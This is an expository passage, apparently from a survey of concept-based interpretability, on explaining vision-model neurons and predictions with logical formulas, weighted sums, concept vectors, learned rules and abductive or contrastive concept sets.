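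But (C AND NOT A) OR B scores 3/4, because it covers all three pixels where the neuron fires and one where it doesn't. The search never finds this formula because the first step, C AND NOT A, scores only 1/3 and drops out of the beam. A reader of "A AND B" would also think that the neuron responds to concept A, while the better formula contains "NOT A".

Mu and Andreas used a beam of width ten, which would be wide enough for this example. But 1,105 concepts form millions of possible pairs, and a useful first step can easily rank below tenth.

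### Formulas for a scene classifier

With one concept per neuron, the mean IoU was 0.059. It rose to 0.099 when Mu and Andreas allowed up to ten concepts, and longer formulas raised it little further. Some of this increase is automatic, because a limit of ten still allows shorter formulas, so the best score cannot fall. Extra terms can also fit chance patterns in the dataset.

The formulas also still fit the neurons only loosely. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) applied the same method to the last layer of ResNet-18 with formulas of three concepts. On average, a formula covered 15% of the area where its neuron fired most strongly, and the neuron fired that strongly on 18% of the area that the formula picked out.

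A formula can still correct a misleading label. Network Dissection labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, lists eight kinds of sports ground, including tennis courts and baseball fields, and excludes football fields and railings. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label.

Mu and Andreas inspected the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69%) responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, which means that they fired for at least some unrelated things. The 88 meaningful neurons divided as follows:

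| Kind of formula | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related names | 50 | various kinds of tower |
| Concepts with unrelated names but a shared appearance | 28 | cradle OR bus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept, using AND NOT | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

Cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for rails, so the formula lists things that have them instead. This makes it hard to judge whether the concepts in a formula are unrelated, because they may share a visual property that nobody has annotated. The share of neurons counted as polysemantic therefore depends on how readily the person inspecting them sees such a property.

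Longer formulas also made the descriptions more distinctive. With single concepts, 15 neurons had the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belonged to just one neuron. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the neurons are specialised. But there are billions of possible formulas, so even neurons that respond to similar things will rarely get the same one.

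They also compared each neuron's IoU with the network's accuracy on the inputs that made the neuron fire. In the scene classifier, accuracy tended to be higher when neurons with a higher IoU fired, although the correlation was modest (0.31). In a network trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. There, neurons with a high IoU often responded to crude cues, such as the word "nobody". A high IoU shows that a formula describes a neuron well, but the neuron may still be detecting a cue that the network shouldn't rely on.

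### Changing a prediction by pasting in a concept

If a formula describes a neuron correctly, it should help people predict how the network reacts to a changed picture. Mu and Andreas tested this on neurons in the layer just before the class scores. The weights connecting these neurons to a class show which of them contribute most to it.

A neuron for water that isn't blue was one of the main contributors to the prediction "swimming hole". When the researchers turned the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the prediction changed to "grotto". A neuron that contributed to "clean room" (a dust-free laboratory) also fired for ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

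The researchers also tried the edited pictures on three other networks trained on the same scenes. The blue water misled many of them, which suggests that different networks learn the same bias from the training photographs. The igloo misled only the network whose neurons they had examined. If the pasted image was too small, the original prediction did not change.

These edits are better evidence than overlap alone because the researchers changed the picture and observed the result. But they are only a few examples made by hand. Turning water blue also changes the activations of many other neurons, so the switch to "grotto" doesn't prove that this one neuron caused it. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof, and against concluding that the network doesn't encode a concept just because no formula includes it.

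### Guaranteeing the best formula

For years nobody knew how often beam search missed the best formula, because checking every formula takes too long. With Broden's 1,198 concepts and three operators (OR, AND and AND NOT), there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. At the five milliseconds per formula that La Rosa and Gilpin assume, checking them all would take about two and a half years for one neuron. They estimate 400 million hours, which is much more than their own formula for the number of combinations implies.

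They avoid most of this work by calculating bounds. For each partial formula, their algorithm computes an upper bound on the IoU that any extension could reach and a lower bound that is certainly within reach. If the upper bound of one partial formula is below the lower bound of another, the algorithm can discard the first and all its extensions.

In the six-pixel example, suppose the search can add one more concept to A OR B. This formula covers pixels 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, but the neuron fires only on pixels 1, 2 and 3.

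- Adding a concept with OR can't remove the three wrong pixels. Even if it adds pixel 3, the IoU is at most 3/6.
- AND NOT can remove only pixels that carry the new concept's label. Pixel 4 carries no label except B, so it stays, and the IoU is at most 2/4.
- AND could remove all three wrong pixels, but it can't add pixel 3. The IoU is at most 2/3.

So no three-concept formula that starts with A OR B can score above 2/3. Once the search has found the formula that scores 3/4, it can skip all of these formulas without scoring them.

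The bounds are tightest where pixels have only one label, because the algorithm can calculate exactly what each operator does there. OR adds the new concept's pixels, AND removes every single-label pixel, and AND NOT keeps the existing ones. For pixels with several labels, it can calculate only the minimum and maximum overlap between two masks. It first calculates rough bounds from totals for the whole dataset, then refines the promising ones image by image. It always continues with the formula that has the highest upper bound. Because the upper bounds are never too low, it can stop without missing a better formula once none of the remaining bounds exceeds the best IoU found.

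La Rosa and Gilpin timed the search on 50 neurons of ResNet-18, with up to three concepts per formula. They compared it with ordinary beam search and with a beam search that uses some of their bounds to skip unpromising formulas, both with a beam width of five.

| Probing dataset | Concepts | Optimal search, per neuron | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25, never overlapping | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
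| ADE20K (extended) | 847, never overlapping | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| Broden | 1,198, often overlapping | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 123 s |

On Broden, the optimal search calculated bounds more than 100 million times per neuron but calculated the exact IoU of only 47 formulas on average. The search takes an hour and a half per neuron, which is feasible for a few neurons, but all 512 neurons in the layer would take about 34 days on a single graphics card. It is slowest for neurons that no formula fits well, because many formulas then have similar scores.

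Also, "optimal" here means best among formulas that add one concept at a time and never use a concept twice. These don't include "bed AND NOT (white AND hospital)", which would exclude only white hospital beds.

### How much beam search misses

With Broden, beam search failed to find the optimal formula for 9% of the neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The optimal formulas were only slightly better by IoU, the measure beam search uses. For the neurons where the two searches disagreed, the optimal search raised the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161.

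Beam search and optimal search can return very different formulas with similar scores. For neuron 56 of ResNet-18, beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045. The optimal formula is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051. A reader of the first formula would expect the neuron to fire for lamps, while the second describes dining furniture. For one neuron in AlexNet, beam search found roads in street scenes that aren't white, and the optimal search found floors in waiting rooms and home poolrooms. Both formulas score about 0.03, below the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires, so neither is a good description.

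Near ties like these are also a problem for the optimal search. Neuron 45 of ResNet-18 has the optimal formula "(house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof", with an IoU of 0.1633. Beam search returned the same formula with "manufactured home" in place of "outdoor garage", which scored 0.1632. The evidence for houses and roofs is reasonable, but the choice of what to exclude is nearly arbitrary. A list of all formulas within a small margin of the best would show which terms are stable. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest returning several formulas for neurons with many similar solutions, though a list is harder to read.

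### NOT clauses that the data never test

Two formulas can have the same IoU but different meanings. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron fires for ball pits unless they are in a dining room. But no picture in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so nobody has observed what the neuron does in that case. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exclusion only to flowers. The dataset does contain flowers in dining rooms, so there is evidence for that exclusion.

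Both formulas pick out the same pixels, so they have the same IoU. The second is better because it implies nothing about a situation that is missing from the data. A method that guarantees the highest IoU can therefore still return a formula with an untested NOT clause.

The same thing can happen when two concepts often appear in the same picture. For neuron 91 of ResNet-18, "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky" and "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent" both score 0.0611. Tents and sky can appear in the same photograph, but annotators don't label tent pixels as sky, so "tent AND NOT sky" picks out the same pixels as "tent". The pasture label covers the whole scene, including its sky, so excluding sky does change which pixels "pasture" picks out.

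In 17% of the disagreements in ResNet-18 and 27% in DenseNet-161, the two formulas had equal IoU but connected the concepts differently. These cases make up about 1.5% and 11% of all neurons. The count covers only neurons for which the two searches returned different formulas, so it misses any untested NOT clause on which they agreed.

A user can check a NOT clause by counting the pixels that carry both the included and the excluded concept. If there are none, the data don't support the clause. Otherwise, the user can check whether the neuron fires on those pixels. In the six-pixel example, three pixels carry both C and A, and the neuron fires on only one of them. This is some evidence for "C AND NOT A", although the clause also excludes that one pixel, which B then has to restore.

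Even a tested NOT clause shows only where the neuron's highest activations lie. *What is Missing?* (2026) uses the term "encoded absence" only where the presence of a concept lowers the activation, and the overlap of masks doesn't establish that. La Rosa and Gilpin use the same term for what AND NOT captures.

### Looking below the highest activations

The formulas so far describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), who introduced *CoSy* to test neuron descriptions, point out that the images that activate a neuron most may not represent its overall behaviour. Later layers also receive the weaker activations, so a classifier can use them.

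La Rosa and colleagues therefore divide all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means and search for a separate formula in each. Ordinary beam search would be too slow for this, since it took more than an hour per neuron for a single range. So they estimate each candidate formula's IoU from the size and position of the concept masks, and calculate it exactly only for the promising ones. In their comparison, this reduced the number of exact calculations per neuron from 39,656 to 129, and the time to under two minutes.

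For ResNet-18, the results for the five ranges, each with formulas of three concepts, were as follows:

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Neurons with only a default formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The formulas for the lowest activations have the highest IoU but are the least informative. They are typically lists of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across many neurons. La Rosa and colleagues call these default labels, and found them in every range when they ran the method on untrained networks, whose activations are essentially random. The scores are high because the lowest range and common colours both cover large areas. IoU values from different ranges therefore can't be compared directly, and a score means little unless we know what a random network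 would get.

Above the default range, the formulas often become more specific as the activation rises. Weaker activations may cover buildings or sky, while stronger ones cover particular objects, often surrounded by the weaker activations in the image. Neuron 455, for instance, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Other neurons respond to unrelated concepts in different ranges. Neuron 368 responds to windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third, so a user who saw only the top range would learn about only one of them.

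La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons across the whole activation range and found that about 85% fired for unrelated concepts, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the highest activations. They note that such judgements are subjective. Their criterion is also much stricter, because a neuron passes only if the formulas for all five ranges are related. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing something unrelated, about 84% of neurons would fail in at least one, so the higher figure doesn't show that weaker activations are less coherent than strong ones. But it shows that a simple description of the top range rarely covers everything a neuron responds to.

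### Adding position and hierarchy

AND, OR and NOT can't express where things are relative to each other. "Light AND vehicle" matches pixels that carry both labels, but an ambulance has a light on top of a vehicle. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" for later work. La Rosa and Gilpin credit Harth (2022) with adding relative position, and cite Massidda and Bacciu (2023) for using hierarchies of concepts. A hierarchy could shorten the formula for neuron 106, because tennis courts and baseball fields are both kinds of sports ground.

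Each new operator makes the search larger. The optimal search can include a new operator only if researchers work out how it could raise or lower the IoU, and the guarantee of optimality holds only for operators that never pick out a pixel that neither concept covers. "If A then B" fails this condition because it is true of every pixel without A, including those without B.

Other extensions reduce the need for concepts outlined in images. La Rosa and Gilpin have also used an external model to supply the masks in an open-vocabulary version of the method. INVERT, which Kopf and colleagues include in their comparison of methods, needs no masks. It scores a formula by how well the neuron's activation separates images that match the formula from images that don't.

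All the neurons described above belong to convolutional networks, where an activation has a clear position in the picture. How to map an activation back to pixels is less obvious in transformers, the design behind many newer image models. La Rosa and Gilpin leave this mapping to future research, but their search would work unchanged once it existed.

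## Combining concepts by weighted sums, vectors and learned rules

The formulas of Mu and Andreas either include a concept or leave it out. A weighted sum instead gives each concept a numerical weight, so one concept can count for more than another and several weak signs can add up to a strong one.

### Scoring a class

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used the following formula to explain the idea to participants in a user study. It describes when a scene classifier predicts "golf course":

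score = 3.71 + 2.61 grass + 1.85 sky + 1.03 person − 1.94 building − 1.75 wall − 0.87 road

Each concept counts as 1 if the photograph shows it and 0 if it doesn't. A photograph with grass and sky but none of the other four concepts scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. Another photograph, with a building, sky, a person and a road, scores only 3.78, but it scores 5.83 on a similar formula for "street", so the formulas predict "street".

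The researchers run the classifier on a probing dataset and record its labels. They then use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict those labels from the concepts people have marked in the pictures. A penalty on large weights pushes many of them to zero, which shortens the formula, though one explanation of "bedroom" still has 37 concepts. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the penalty may remove one of them, so the classifier may well use a concept that isn't in the formula. The weights also depend heavily on the choice of probing dataset.

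Such a formula only approximates the classifier's behaviour. In many concept bottleneck models, however, the final step is itself a weighted sum, so the weights show exactly how the model gets from its predicted concepts to a class.

### What a negative weight means

The weight of −1.94 for "building" means that a photograph without a building scores 1.94 higher than an otherwise identical one with a building. In this limited sense, the absence of a building counts towards "golf course". Replacing the building term with "+1.94 NOT building" and lowering the constant from 3.71 to 1.77 leaves every score unchanged.

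But most things that aren't golf courses have no buildings in them either, so the absence of a building is not specific evidence for a golf course. A photograph of the open sea, with sky but none of the other five concepts, would score 5.56, more than the street photograph.

The sign of a weight can also mislead on its own, because the prediction depends only on which class scores highest. Adding 2 to the "building" weight of every class would change the weight for "golf course" to +0.06, but the formulas would still predict the same class for every photograph. One has to compare the weights for "street" and "golf course" to tell whether a building favours "street" over "golf course".

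A negative weight also does not show that anything in the network responds to buildings. The "bedroom" formula has negative weights for coffee tables (−1.5) and sofas (−1.3). The network may respond to these objects or to something else that living rooms have and bedrooms lack. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest generating pictures with and without a concept to see whether the prediction changes.

### A pattern that no weighted sum can express

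As the toy example for TCAV showed, a weighted sum can express AND or OR, depending on the cut-off. It can also express AND NOT, since "stripe − light − 0.5" is above zero only if a picture has a stripe and no light. But a weighted sum can't express a pattern in which one concept's effect reverses depending on another.

Suppose someone stamps text on all the photographs in a dataset with two classes. The stamp is a date in white or yellow, with or without a time, and the four kinds are equally common:

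| Stamp | yellow | time | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| White date | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow date and time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow date | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| White date and time | 0 | 1 | 2 |

SECA's automatic search can miss this kind of pattern, because neither concept predicts the class alone but the two together predict it perfectly.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum, *a* × yellow + *b* × time + *c*, where a positive score means class 1 and a negative score means class 2. The first two rows require *c* > 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* > 0, which add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0. The last two rows require *a* + *c* < 0 and *b* + *c* < 0, which add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c* < 0. These results contradict each other, so no weighted sum can separate the two classes.

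A neural network can learn this pattern, but a weighted sum fitted to the network's labels would give both concepts weights of about zero, and a reader would conclude that the text doesn't matter. Adding a term for the pair fixes this. The score 1 − 2 yellow − 2 time + 4 (yellow AND time) is +1 for every photograph in class 1 and −1 for every photograph in class 2. But someone has to think of adding that term or try all the pairs, and the 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used form 6,216 pairs.

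### Weighted sums for neurons

A neuron's activation is a number, so a weighted sum of concepts can describe it without a threshold that divides activations into "fires" and "doesn't fire". In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argue that such a threshold loses too much information. They set the activation of each neuron in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 pictures. On average, the 100 pictures that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31%.

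The method estimates the probability that each concept is present in each picture, using either human labels or SigLIP, a vision-language model. It then looks for a short weighted sum of these probabilities that predicts the neuron's average activation over the picture. The search adds one concept at a time and stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no candidate raises the correlation with the real activations by at least 0.02. The sums for ResNet-50 average between four and five concepts.

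One of these sums begins "2.78 snowmobile + 2.60 ski + 1.97 sled". The neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Earlier methods, which examined only the top activations, missed the weaker response to dogs.

To test the explanations, Oikarinen and Weng had a second SigLIP model predict each neuron's activation on new pictures from the explanation alone. In ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, which gives each neuron a single concept and was the best of the three earlier methods they tested. Part of the advantage came from using related models to write and test the explanations. With a different model as the tester, the correlations fell to 0.30 and 0.17.

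A correlation of 0.38 means the explanation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. A stricter test replaces the real activation with the predicted one and measures how much the network's error changes. A perfect explanation would score 1, and always predicting the neuron's average would score 0. The weighted sums scored 0.07. The researchers suspect that many neurons have no short description.

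They prefer sums to logical formulas because sums need no threshold and take only about four seconds per neuron to find. But none of the three methods they compare uses logical formulas, so the experiment doesn't show which form describes neurons better. Sums are more practical for transformers, because the method needs only one activation per picture and no map back to pixels. In one transformer, the average correlation was 0.35, and a few neurons exceeded 0.9.

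These explanations also reveal little about encoded absence. The search picks its candidates from the concepts with the highest weights, so it almost never considers a concept that lowers the activation.

### Do concept vectors add up?

If a concept is a direction in a network's activations, the natural way to combine two concepts is to add their vectors. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked whether the vectors for "white bird" and "small bird" add up to one for "small white bird". They used CLIP, a vision-language model that turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. They scored a picture for a concept by the cosine of the angle between the picture's embedding and the concept vector. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

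PCA, a standard method, found one direction for white birds and another for small birds, but the pictures closest to the sum of these directions were not small white birds.

To find out what vectors that do add up look like, the researchers took pictures with known labels and averaged the embeddings of all the pictures that shared a concept. They first subtracted the average of the whole dataset from every embedding. Two properties stood out:

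- Concepts that belong to different attributes, such as a colour and a size, had nearly orthogonal vectors.
- Concepts that belong to the same attribute, such as two colours, generally did not.

The first property keeps the concepts from interfering with each other, so moving in the "white" direction doesn't change a picture's score for "small". The second follows from subtracting the average. If a dataset has equal numbers of red and blue objects and no others, the two colour vectors cancel out, so "red" points in exactly the opposite direction to "blue". The researchers explain on their blog, DebugML, that PCA makes all concept vectors orthogonal, including those for two colours, while ACE doesn't require any to be.

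Adding two vectors isn't equivalent to AND, even if they have both properties. The score for the sum is a weighted sum of the two vectors' scores, so a high score on one concept can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose a small white bird scores 0.5 for "white" and 0.3 for "small", while a large, bright white bird scores 0.9 and 0.1. The large bird has the higher total, even if every white bird scores above every non-white bird for "white" and every small bird scores above every bird that isn't small for "small". Stein and colleagues give a proof that orthogonal vectors which rank pictures perfectly for two concepts also rank them perfectly for the combination, but the proof omits pictures that show only one of the two concepts, such as the picture of the large white bird.

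### Compositional Concept Extraction

Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), their method for finding vectors with both properties, needs no concept labels. It looks for all the concepts of one attribute together:

1. Choose a few random directions in the space of embeddings. Together they form a subspace.
2. Project every embedding onto the subspace and group the results with a version of k-means that compares directions.
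3. Adjust the subspace slightly so that the groups become more compact and further apart, while their centres stay close to the centres of the same groups in the full space.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle. Their centres are the concept vectors for one attribute, for example the colours.
5. Remove that subspace from all the embeddings and start again with what remains, which may produce the sizes.

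Step 5 makes the vectors of each new attribute orthogonal to those of all earlier attributes, but vectors within an attribute need not be orthogonal to each other. The user must choose the number of attributes and the number of concepts in each.

Stein and colleagues tested CCE on three collections of images and two of text. On small labelled sets from three of them, they measured how closely the extracted vectors matched the averages for the labelled concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. On four of the full collections, they trained a simple classifier on the concept scores. The table compares CCE with the best of the other methods on each measure:

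| Dataset | Match with labelled concepts: CCE / best other | Classification accuracy: CCE / best other |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (computer-generated coloured shapes) | 0.99 / 0.75 | not tested |
| CUB (bird photographs) | 0.77 / 0.72 | 76.5% / 75.8% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | not tested | 80.1% / 79.7% |
| Truth (true and false statements) | 0.80 / 0.69 | 87.9% / 87.5% |
| News (newsgroup posts) | not tested | 61.7% / 62.2% |

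CCE recovered the labelled concepts better than the other methods, by a wide margin for the artificial shapes. Its gains in classification were below one percentage point, and another method did better on the newsgroup posts.

The researchers also tested how well the scores for two concepts predict their combination. This test comes closest to the original question about small white birds. For the shapes, CCE got a perfect average precision of 1.00, against 0.98 for PCA. For the birds, CCE got 0.65 and PCA 0.66, and the averages from labelled pictures reached only 0.81. So for real photographs, the evidence that CCE's concepts combine better than PCA's is weak.

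CCE found combinations that nobody had labelled. One vector matched photographs of birds in people's hands, and adding it to the vector for "white birds" retrieved photographs of white birds in hands. The researchers had to name these concepts themselves by looking at the top-matching pictures. They also point out that addition can't produce some combinations, such as "hot dog" from "hot" and "dog".

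### Reading a rule from a table of predictions

Some classifiers avoid the limits of weighted sums by learning AND, OR and NOT rules over concepts. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) replace the final step of a concept bottleneck model with a small neural network from which they can extract rules.

A rule with a hundred concepts would be useless, so they train the network to use only a few. For each class, they calculate each concept's share of the importance, *α*, from the size of the weights attached to it. The shares add up to 1. Training then penalises the entropy of the shares:

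H = −Σ α log α

Entropy is zero if one concept has all the importance and highest if all concepts matter equally. The network therefore learns to rely on a few concepts unless using more clearly improves its predictions.

After training, the researchers round every concept value to yes or no and list the combinations that occur, with the network's prediction for each. Suppose "stripe" and "light" are the only important concepts for "ambulance", and the network predicts "ambulance" for pictures with both and for pictures with only a light. Each case becomes an AND formula, and OR joins them:

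(stripe AND light) OR (NOT stripe AND light)

Standard algorithms simplify this to "light". To keep rules short, the method starts with the AND formulas that cover the most pictures and adds others only while they improve accuracy on separate pictures.

The resulting rule may contain an untested NOT clause, as some neuron formulas do. If no picture in the data had both a stripe and a light, the first AND formula would be missing and the rule would be "NOT stripe AND light".

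More recent models build logic into the network. *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes layers in which each unit is an AND or OR of earlier units, so people can read the rules from the connections. *LogicCBMs* (2025) also adds logic to concept-based learning.

### Neural Logic Networks

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier design of this kind so that one weight can require either the presence or the absence of a concept. The paper tests the network on tabular data instead of images, but the network's inputs are concept values like those in a bottleneck model.

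Each rule is an AND unit with a weight between −1 and 1 for every concept. A weight of 1 means that the concept must be present, −1 that it must be absent, and 0 that it has no effect. The unit multiplies one factor per concept. If *p* is the probability that the concept is present, the factor is 1 − *w*(1 − *p*) for a positive weight *w* and 1 − |*w*|*p* for a negative weight.

For "stripe AND NOT light", the weights are 1 and −1. If a picture has a stripe with probability 0.9 and a light with probability 0.2, the result is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the light is certain, the result is 0, however clear the stripe is. In the golf-course formula, a building also has a negative weight, but it only subtracts 1.94 points, which grass can offset.

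An OR unit then combines the rules for each class. If two rules have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.5, the class has a probability of 1 − (0.28 × 0.5) = 0.86. The model also multiplies each rule's probability by a number that allows for missing information, since a class may be wrong even when its rule holds, because of something that isn't in the data.

Training produces weights such as 0.8 or −0.65, which are hard to interpret. The method therefore rounds them one at a time to either 0 or ±1, whichever gives the smaller error. It then removes conditions that don't improve the predictions.

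In one test, the network learned to determine whether a finished tic-tac-toe board was a win for X. It classified all the boards correctly and found exactly the eight rules that define a win, one for each row, column and diagonal. An earlier logic network with a weighted sum as its last step was just as accurate, but it used 314 rules on average.

In a preliminary run, the network found a different set of rules with the same perfect accuracy. It required that a diagonal have no O, instead of requiring three Xs there. This works because any line of three Os must cross both diagonals, so O can't have won if one of them has no O. The game can't have been a draw either, because a full board with no O on that diagonal would have three Xs there, which is a win for X. The same data can support a rule about presence and a rule about absence equally well, and which one a user gets may depend on the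 random start of the training.

The researchers also used medical records to predict chronic kidney disease. One learned rule predicts the disease if albumin is present, haemoglobin is below 14.9 grams per decilitre and red cells make up less than 48.3% of the blood. Together with three other rules, it classified all 400 patients correctly, but the researchers had used the same 400 patients to select the rules. Networks with about seven rules on average had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 98.1% on patients not used in training.

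Learned rules do badly on tasks that suit weighted sums. In one dataset, the task is to predict which way a balance tips, which depends on weight times distance on each side. Rules would have to list nearly all 625 cases separately. The Neural Logic Network had an F1 score of 54% to 58%, depending on how the researchers coded the inputs, while the earlier network with a weighted sum at the end scored 74% to 79%.

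### Hidden class information in predicted concepts

The kidney rules use measured values, but an image classifier has to predict its concepts from pixels before it can apply a rule. The predicted values may then contain information about the class beyond the concepts they are named after, which is the leakage that Park describes.

Barbiero and colleagues give an example of two pictures with concept values (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9). Both round to "no, yes", so the same rule applies to both, but the network that predicts the class receives the original values. If the second concept is "stripe" and its value tends to be higher for ambulances than for striped vans, the network can use the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 to tell them apart. The extracted rule would include only the presence of a stripe. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting such a concept into finer ones. Hierarchical bottleneck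 models extend this idea.

Hard bottleneck models pass on only yes/no values, so they can't use such small differences. But these values can still carry hidden information if the model's concept errors depend on the class. If nearly all ambulances in the training data have stripes, the model may learn to predict a stripe on anything that looks like an ambulance. The rule "stripe → ambulance" would then be accurate for the stripes the model predicts but unreliable for actual stripes. A model with many concepts has more than enough combinations to encode the class this way, since eight yes/no values can give each of 200 bird species its own combination.

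One can check this by comparing the predicted concepts with human labels separately for each class. If the model predicts stripes on ambulances that have none but rarely does so on plain vans, its "stripe" value partly indicates the class. One can also apply the rule to the human labels instead of the predicted values. If accuracy drops a lot, the rule depends on something in the predicted values other than the concepts people see.

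## Finding the smallest sets of concepts that keep or change a prediction

Many of the rules so far describe which concepts tend to occur with a label. To find out whether a particular prediction depends on those concepts, one can erase them from the classifier's internal representation of a photograph and see whether the label changes. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, by Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, combines erasure with a search for two kinds of concept set:

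- An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that keeps the label when one erases all the others.
- A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the label.

A set of concepts is "smallest" if no smaller part of it would be enough to keep or change the prediction, so one photograph can have several smallest sets of different sizes. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) describes abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "Why not?".

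### A classifier with three concepts

Suppose a classifier labels a vehicle "ambulance" if it has a cross and also a light or a stripe, and "van" otherwise. For a photograph that shows all three concepts, there are eight possibilities:

| Concepts kept | Concepts erased | Label |
|---|---|---|
| cross, light, stripe | none | ambulance |
| cross, light | stripe | ambulance |
| cross, stripe | light | ambulance |
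| light, stripe | cross | van |
| cross | light, stripe | van |
| light | cross, stripe | van |
| stripe | cross, light | van |
| none | cross, light, stripe | van |

The abductive explanations are {cross, light} and {cross, stripe}. The contrastive explanations are {cross} and {light, stripe}. Erasing the cross and the stripe together also changes the label, but that pair isn't a smallest set because erasing the cross alone is enough.

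Each abductive set shares at least one concept with each contrastive set. For example, {cross, light} shares the cross with {cross} and the light with {light, stripe}. If an abductive set and a contrastive set had no concepts in common, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set intact, so the label would have to both change and stay the same.

In *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the abductive explanations are exactly the smallest sets that share a member with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. A complete list of one kind is therefore enough to work out the other.

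According to *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), earlier work on images mostly applied these definitions to pixels or groups of pixels. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) applies them to networks that compare a picture with learned prototypes. In the original definition, an abductive explanation must preserve the label whatever values the other features take. Canizales and colleagues' version is weaker because it considers only cases where each of the other concepts stays as it is in the photograph or disappears. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label every vehicle with a cross and a light "ambulance".

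### Turning words into concept vectors

TCAV learns a concept vector from example photographs. Canizales and colleagues get theirs from CLIP, the vision-language model that Stein and colleagues also used. CLIP gives similar embeddings to a picture and a text that describes it. To make a concept vector without labelled pictures, they insert a word such as "sea" into dozens of captions, like "a blurry photo of the sea", and average the captions' embeddings.

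However, CLIP's picture and text embeddings lie in separate regions. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the embeddings of two pictures or two texts, but close to zero between those of a picture and a text. They correct for this by subtracting the average picture embedding from each picture's embedding and the average text embedding from each text's embedding. Canizales and colleagues do the same.

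To explain a classifier other than CLIP, they fit a linear map from its representation to CLIP's, and another map back. They translate a photograph's activations into CLIP's space, erase concepts there and translate the result back. The rest of the classifier, called the head, then chooses a label.

A concept erased in CLIP's space may not be fully erased once the result is mapped back to the classifier's own representation. In one test, the researchers chose photographs with wheels but no ears, and used a separately trained linear model to measure "wheels" in the classifier's representation. Erasing wheels in CLIP's space lowered the wheel score only from 0.92 to 0.79. Erasing ears, which weren't in the photographs, also lowered it, to 0.84. Other results were better, such as in ResNet-18, where erasing wings lowered the wing score from 0.18 to −0.27. But the researchers count an erasure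 as successful whenever the score falls, which doesn't show that the concept is gone.

### Three ways to erase a concept

Canizales and colleagues compare three erasure methods. Their own method, Ortho, sets the scores of the erased concepts to zero, keeps the scores of all the others and changes the embedding as little as possible. A concept's score here is the dot product of its vector with the embedding. The formula is

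r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

Here z is the original embedding, r is the new one, and the columns of C are the concept vectors. Cᵀz lists the current scores, and t lists the desired ones, with a zero for each erased concept. The matrix G = CᵀC contains the dot products between concept vectors. Its pseudoinverse G⁺, which equals the ordinary inverse when G is invertible, corrects for overlap between concepts.

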